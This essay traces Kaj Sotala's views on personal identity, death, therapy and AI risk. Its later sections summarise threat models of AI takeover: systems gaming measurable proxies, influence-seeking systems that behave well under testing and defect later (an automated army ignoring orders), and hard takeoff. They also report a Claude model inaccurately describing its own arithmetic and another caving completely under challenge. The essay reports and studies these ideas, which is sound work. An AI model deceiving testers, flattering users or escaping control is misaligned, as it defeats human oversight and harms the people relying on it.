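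In the LessWrong discussion *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity*, Sotala summarized the 2013 argument and added that, as far as knowledge goes, no definition of the self seems better than any other, though some might be more useful for making decisions. In a follow-up comment, the writer, probably Sotala again, reports basically accepting Parfit's theory when reasoning deliberately but remaining uncomfortable with it in fast, intuitive thinking, a split that the 2013 argument predicts.

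### Two copies and a firing squad

One commenter under the 2024 post thought Sotala was wrong. They argued that personal identity exists as preserved information, and that your brain a moment from now is the only other physical system with nearly the same memories and personality as your brain now.

Sotala replied that the phrase "in some sense" had allowed for this. They considered the definition valid, but it did not move them as their old intuitive sense of identity had. They also thought it clashed with other intuitions. If someone made an identical copy of Sotala, the definition would imply that Sotala should not care which of the two lived, but Sotala suspected both would want to be the survivor. The commenter answered that a short private conversation with the copy would change Sotala's mind.

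Sotala then imagined a more vivid case, in which somebody copies them and draws lots to decide which of the two faces a firing squad and which goes free. If they were the one condemned and had a couple of days for the thought to sink in, Sotala expected to feel visceral terror at never seeing their loved ones again. The other copy's survival might bring some comfort, but they doubted that any conversation could do much about such a primal reaction.

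The case is less damaging to the commenter's definition than Sotala suggests. The definition refers to the *only* other system with similar information, so it doesn't clearly apply once there are two. A commenter on the 2013 post had also described a way to accept both intuitions. They would care equally about all their future copies before the copying, and each copy would treat the others as separate people afterwards.

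The firing squad is more awkward for Sotala's own view. If they die and are reborn all the time, one more death should not terrify them, yet they expect it would. Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death*, seems much more at ease with a similar theory. He does not find thought experiments about copying and splitting strange, because he thinks people who have some things in common with him already replace him all the time.

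Another commenter under the 2024 post suspected Sotala of an error like one people often make about free will, when they correctly notice that they lack some absolute kind of freedom and then wrongly dismiss the feelings that led them to believe in it. After reading about relation R, the commenter revised this criticism, arguing that our knowledge of psychological connectedness is rough and that the real relation may reach surprisingly far. In the commenter's view, Sotala had replaced that relation with a coarse model, found that the model barely distinguished one person from another, and so feared death less.

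Sotala's reply mainly addressed the comparison to free will. They treated the underlying feelings as real, since they clearly did things that would make them better off later. But they felt less continuity with the Sotala who might be alive in fifty years, so the thought of that person dying of old age no longer frightened them as viscerally.

Connectedness that fades with time is a better explanation than the line about dying all the time. It explains why a firing squad in two days is terrifying and old age in fifty years is not, whereas constant death and rebirth would make tomorrow as foreign as the distant future. But it does not fully answer the commenter's revised charge that a crude theory had changed how much continuity Sotala feels, because Sotala is reporting that same feeling.

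### Whether death is any less bad

Even if Parfit is right and Sotala's fear has faded for good reasons, it does not follow that a longer life is worth less. Sotala had lost a motive for pursuing life extension, but told the same commenter that they would prefer their future self to live for hundreds of years, if that were possible in non-dystopian conditions.

Readers had argued about this under Sotala's 2013 post. Lukas Gloor asked whether staying alive amounted to bringing new conscious selves into existence, in which case wanting to live as long as possible would look like an arbitrary preference for one group of future moments. Elithrion replied that most judgements would stay the same once people redefined their terms, and that death could mean the end of a particular process of pursuing goals. Elithrion added that the preference for keeping one's own process going might be arbitrary,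 but so are preferences in general. Ghatanathoah thought the post was good scientific analysis with no major moral implications, and was horrified by the idea that doubts about personal identity are a reason not to care about individual people.

Like Sotala, a third commenter had become much less afraid of dying after rejecting subjective expectation. They still said it was bad to die at the time set by biology, but they did not want to live forever for no good reason. Given limited resources, they preferred a world of many varied individuals to one that maintained the same people indefinitely. Someone who believed in a lasting self could make the same argument, since it rests on resources and variety.

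A commenter in *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity* argued that Parfit's theory did not support the comfort he drew from it. If R is what matters, and nobody left after a death has R to the person who died, then death is as bad as ever. Another participant said that they, like Parfit, had come to care less about personal identity. Having children and passing on ideas now seemed to them cheaper and more effective than cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as ways to leave something of themselves in the future.

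The objection from R seems right to me about how bad death is when it comes. A 30-year-old may have only weak connections to the 90-year-old who will die, but at 89 the same person will have very strong ones, and will lose as much by dying within the year as a younger person would. Distance in time makes death less frightening to think about, but no less bad for the person who eventually faces it.

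In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) discusses critics of Parfit who argue, following Kant, that people have good practical grounds for setting the theory aside when deciding how to live, even if it is true. Anomaly thinks these replies fail. But even if the theory should guide decisions, it doesn't settle how much a person should want the later stages of a long life to exist.

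Sotala's view of personal identity complicates the transhumanist promise. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Stefan Weir asks whether artificial parts could take over the functions of a nervous system, whether the result would be a conscious person, and whether that person would be oneself. The promise depends on all three answers being yes. Someone with Sotala's view cannot give a plain yes to the third question, but they could not do so for ordinary ageing either, so an upload need not be worse than growing old. One commenter under the 2024 post thought that Sotala's claim was probably true in a stronger sense over very long periods, because a brain that lived for centuries would drift away from its original values. The commenter thought physical immortality would not be enough to prevent this, but still considered the problem worth solving.

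Another commenter offered a more hopeful picture of such change, from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. The title refers to a geometric method for carrying an arrow across a curved surface while keeping its direction as constant as possible. When an arrow is carried this way from a globe's equator to its North Pole, its final direction depends on the route. In the novel, a nine-year-old boy who can expect to outlive the stars fears turning into someone else. His father tells him that he will never stop changing, but that each day he can honestly choose who to become, based on who he has been and what he has newly seen.

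Sotala had expected to find this theory of identity about as valid as any other. They admitted that they did not fully understand the mathematics, and they doubted that the choice was always conscious, but they liked the idea. It even made them want to live for several hundred years to do it, which is a reason for life extension that does not depend on fear of death.

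## AI as the expected remedy and as the expected danger

By 2024 Sotala no longer hoped that AI would solve their remaining problems, for two independent reasons. They had found better ways of dealing with their own anxiety, and they had come to think that AI was more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

### Therapy instead of waiting

According to Sotala, some of their anxiety and depression came from their personal psychology and history, not transhumanism. They think they had suppressed part of it by focusing on the idea that AI would solve everyone's problems, including their own. They then found that "therapy-type things" and attention to their current circumstances worked better. In a comment under the post, Sotala described the change as a response to evidence, since they had found something that already helped and no longer had to wait for AI.

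This is a good reason to change strategy whatever AI turns out to do. If AI arrives in thirty years, only the thought of it can relieve anyone's anxiety today, and thinking about it doesn't address the causes of that anxiety.

Sotala doesn't name any method of therapy in the 2024 post. Their other writing suggests what they may have had in mind, although this is an inference. *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of LessWrong posts they began in 2019, treats a mind as a collection of partly independent parts with their own aims and beliefs. The series covers internal family systems, a form of therapy in which some parts, the "exiles", carry painful memories. "Managers" try to arrange the person's life so that nothing stirs up those memories, perhaps by keeping the person quiet in company. If the pain breaks through anyway, "firefighters" try to suppress it, for instance with drink or distraction.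 The therapist helps the client get to know the protective parts and then the exile, until the memory no longer seems to need so much protection. On this model, a comforting hope can protect a person from pain for years without changing the source of the pain.

The series also discusses the Buddhist idea of craving, the urge to hold on to pleasant experiences and be rid of unpleasant ones. Someone with a headache feels the pain and usually also demands that it stop, and much of the suffering comes from that demand. In a comment on animal welfare in *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala similarly distinguishes pain from suffering and is very unsure which animals can suffer as well as feel pain.

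Sotala had written about craving before the series. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) survey moral views, including one found in Buddhism and Epicureanism that happiness is the absence of suffering. They do not endorse it over the others. On this view, people without pleasure begin to crave it, and the craving is itself a form of suffering. But someone absorbed in work or calm in meditation may feel no intense pleasure and still lack nothing.

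If this is right, abundance and a cure for ageing would leave a major cause of suffering in place, because rich people who never age can still crave. Therapy and meditation address craving directly and are available now. But outward conditions still matter. Sotala and Gloor cite research in the slums of Calcutta, where people were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect but less satisfied than richer people. They also cite a finding that good and bad feelings are associated with autonomy, respect and having someone to rely on, while life satisfaction is associated with prosperity. This fits Sotala's own account, in which they credit their circumstances as well as therapy.

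### A danger Sotala had studied for years

The forecast is older than the post might suggest. The first version of Sotala's survey with Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), was the paper Sotala was proudest of at the time. The 2015 journal version describes a gradual and a sudden route to disaster.

On the gradual route, employers replace people with AGIs because the machines are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. People leave more and more decisions to the machines, until doing without them would be very hard even if they stopped obeying. The sudden route is the hard takeoff that Sotala discussed in 2012. Someone might discover how to run AGIs on much less hardware, or the AGIs might design faster computers or smarter successors.

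A slow start would not rule out a sudden jump, for a reason similar to Amdahl's law. If AGIs did their share of the research almost instantly, the share left to humans would set the pace. Cutting the human share from 100% to 50% merely doubles the pace, which may look reassuring, but cutting it from 50% to 1% makes research another fifty times faster. (Sotala and Yampolskiy put this last gain at ninety-nine times, which is closer to the total gain over an all-human effort.)

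Indifference to people would be enough for either route; the AGI would not have to hate them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubt that engineers could easily write human values down. A machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy. A machine with most human values but no regard for novelty might fill a solar system with minds repeating one perfect experience forever.

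Sotala and Yampolskiy review dozens of responses to the dangers of AGI. For the medium term they favour regulation, human enhancement, confining AGIs, building AGIs that only answer questions, and giving AGIs motives that make them easier to control. For the long term they put most hope in machines that learn human values. They add that a few safe AGIs are not enough if others remain free to do harm.

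Some proposals would use transhumanist technologies as protection. Uploads might reduce the AGIs' initial lead and gain time, although Sotala and Yampolskiy expected AGIs to outpace uploads eventually. Another proposal is the "AGI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than humans that would help abolish disease, poverty and involuntary death while stopping anyone from building something more dangerous. After a set time, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AGI. This is very close to the remedy Sotala had hoped for. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it had promise but could not tell whether it would work.

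### Fates worse than extinction

By 2017 Sotala was also writing about outcomes worse than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Space colonization could make suffering on this scale possible. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

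Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks (s-risks) are about as severe and probable as extinction risks, and that people can already work on reducing them. The suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. Competition can force people to choose between giving up things they value and losing to rivals who give them up, and anxious uploads might prove more productive than happy ones. Hanson expects uploads to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness also being profitable.

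A superintelligence could be the cure if it became what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-maker with nobody above it. It could then stop the competition and forbid cruelty. It could also be the cause:

- It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them.
- It might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, and mistreat or delete them.
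- It might have almost the right values, with one flaw that ruins the result. Sotala and Gloor think such a near miss could produce much more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals.

In a simple technical version of the near miss, an AI containing a full description *V* of what humans value would maximize −*V* if a single sign changed. Yudkowsky therefore proposed never giving an AI the complete description. Sotala and Gloor also suggest fallback goals that would take over if the main ones failed a safety check, because preventing a terrible future looks much easier than achieving the best one.

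They also report a more hopeful view, that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, farm animals suffer because factory farming is the cheapest way to make meat. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would switch to it out of the same laziness, and the suffering would end. This is a strong point about farming, but it only helps where the cheapest method is also the kinder one.

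In 2017, Sotala still saw superintelligence as a possible protector as well as a threat. They and Gloor considered a future optimized for what people value more likely than one optimized for the opposite, and they did not write that dystopia was more likely than utopia. Sotala's 2024 forecast is darker, but they give it in half a sentence, without a probability or an argument, so readers have to look for the reasons in the comments.

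### The scenario Sotala found most probable

A commenter asked Sotala what kind of dystopia they meant, mentioning s-risks, extinction, a society of uploads and stagnation among the possibilities. Sotala answered "all of the above". Most outcomes felt bad to them, and they saw very few routes to good ones. If they had to pick one, they would choose the scenario in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because it seemed to need little more than for current trends to continue.

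Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error in this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes people much better at the first kind of task than at the second, and the trouble develops from there:

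1. People set AI systems to pursue measurable substitutes for what they care about, such as profit, reported crime or reported satisfaction with life.
2. For a while this works, and people really do get richer.
3. The systems find ways to improve the numbers that defeat their purpose. Companies make money by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.
4. People notice and fix the worst cases. As the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand, they leave the fixing to AI systems too, which also pursue something measurable.
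5. Human reasoning loses its influence over where society is going. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because high-scoring systems get used. Tests may not weed out such systems, since they will behave well when tested. They would make themselves useful while people could still recover from a widespread failure. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover, and the systems would have nothing more to gain from co-operating. The change could also be quiet, for example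 if generals gave an order one day and the automated army ignored it.

Sotala's reason for choosing the essay supports its first half better than its second. Institutions already chase measurable targets at the expense of their purpose, and the first half resembles the gradual route in Sotala's survey with Yampolskiy. The second half depends on training producing influence-seeking systems, and Christiano admits he doesn't know how often it would. He also warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Sotala's choice therefore shows which bad outcome they thought most likely, but not how likely they thought it was.

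### Whether delay would cost lives

The commenter who thought transhumanism would have to wait for a medical superintelligence argued that, if nothing else can cure ageing within a lifetime, pausing AI development means people now alive will die of it. The commenter estimated that a twenty-year pause would lead to more than a billion deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 1.2 billion over twenty years. Deaths from ageing alone would be fewer, but still many hundreds of millions.

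Another commenter replied that whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would reduce the danger. A pause does harm if the risk is low and the pause hardly changes it, but if the risk is high and would be much lower after twenty years, pausing is better even for the personal survival of people who are young enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a twenty-year pause would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, and that an AI that goes well cures ageing. A young adult with a 95% chance of living another twenty years would have a 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% chance of reaching the cure, against 50% without the pause. An old person with a 40% chance of living that long would have only a 36% chance with the pause, and would do better without it. If the pause cut the risk only from 10% to 8%, even the young adult would do slightly worse with it, at 87% against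 90%.

The two commenters then disagreed about whether anyone would learn anything from a pause. The opponent of delay compared AI to games consoles and iPhones, which hackers keep breaking into although nobody has broken the underlying cryptography. The opponent argued that designs fail when people put them into practice, so twenty years of theory would not help much, and also expected the parties to any pause to cheat. The other commenter replied that whether a pause is feasible is a separate question from whether it would be good. They added that basic science and pure mathematics have often led to work that nobody had yet imagined.

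The defender of the pause also argued that preparation is as valuable to people as it is to an AGI. An AGI that thinks very fast could do decades of preparation in a short time, so the more preparation achieves, the more dangerous the AGI is and the more people need a pause to prepare first. This seems right, but it does not show whether preparation achieves a little or a lot.

Opponents of delay are right that waiting would do large and fairly certain harm. But a superintelligence that brought about the future Christiano describes might never deliver the cure, so that harm is not enough by itself to justify going ahead. For someone with Sotala's forecast, the case for going ahead quickly is weak unless they also believe that people would learn almost nothing from a pause.

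### Sotala on AI since 2024

Sotala has since explained why they doubted that human-level AI was close. In a comment that appears to date from early 2025, they wrote that self-driving cars inclined them towards "timelines of decades or more". After a robot-car race in 2007, many people thought that only some engineering remained, but that work took much longer than they expected. Sotala also gave a simple sliding puzzle to four leading models, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, and all four made an illegal move. Sotala thought a general agent, able to run a start-up for example, would also need better long-term memory and the ability to set its own priorities.

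The puzzle test is outdated, since those models are nearly two years old. The point about cars is more durable, because a system that usually works may still be too unreliable to trust.

Sotala's doubts about when AGI would arrive did not make them less worried. In comments on the shortform feed, they described language models as general in a very weird sense, able to perform at PhD level in science exams and yet lose repeatedly at tic-tac-toe. They expected this uneven pattern to last for some time. But an AI could threaten human survival by becoming extremely powerful in some fields, even if it remained far below humans in others. Sotala would therefore rather ask which abilities make a system dangerous than when AGI will arrive. This continues their 2024 outlook and does not return to the old hope of rescue by AI.

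Sotala has changed their mind more about whether language models have experiences. In the December 2025 post *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, they recall assuming that large language models (LLMs) made up the feelings they talked about. The models learn from writing by humans, who claim to have feelings. Google's LaMDA had claimed to meditate. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had also asked one of its Claude models how it added two numbers. The model described the method taught in school, although the researchers could see that it had used a different one.

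An experiment by Anthropic helped change Sotala's mind. The researchers asked a Claude model what word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, then edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have answered "bread". Normally the model called this answer an accident. But when the researchers added the concept of bread to its internal activity as it reread the conversation, it sometimes said it had meant the word. The model therefore seems able, at least sometimes, to consult a record of its earlier states. It also made up a nonsensical reason for the choice, but Sotala points out that people, too, can know what they wanted while inventing the reason why.

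Sotala's interest in introspection also shaped how they interpreted the models. When they challenged a claim by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model gave in completely, and later described giving in as fast and as a kind of relief. This closely resembled Sotala's own experience of crumbling in conversation. They compare such descriptions to Focusing, a method in which people try out words for a vague bodily feeling until some fit. But they accept that the model might only be imitating what people write about themselves. Training can also distort the evidence in the other direction, since companies may teach models to deny having any inner life.

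Sotala leans towards thinking that language models have "functional feelings", internal states that match what the models report and play roughly the role that feelings play in people. Sotala does not know whether the models have subjective experience, and other researchers are also unsure. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts when computers would first have subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050, though the sample probably overrepresented people who take the idea seriously. The experts disagreed on whether the lives of such minds would be good or bad overall.

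The December 2025 post revises Sotala's view of language models, but it fits the concerns of the 2017 paper. Sotala and Gloor warned there that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI is likely to create. A functional feeling doesn't amount to suffering, and Sotala doesn't claim that today's models suffer. But Sotala is uncertain enough to treat them with some respect when talking to them, "just to be sure".
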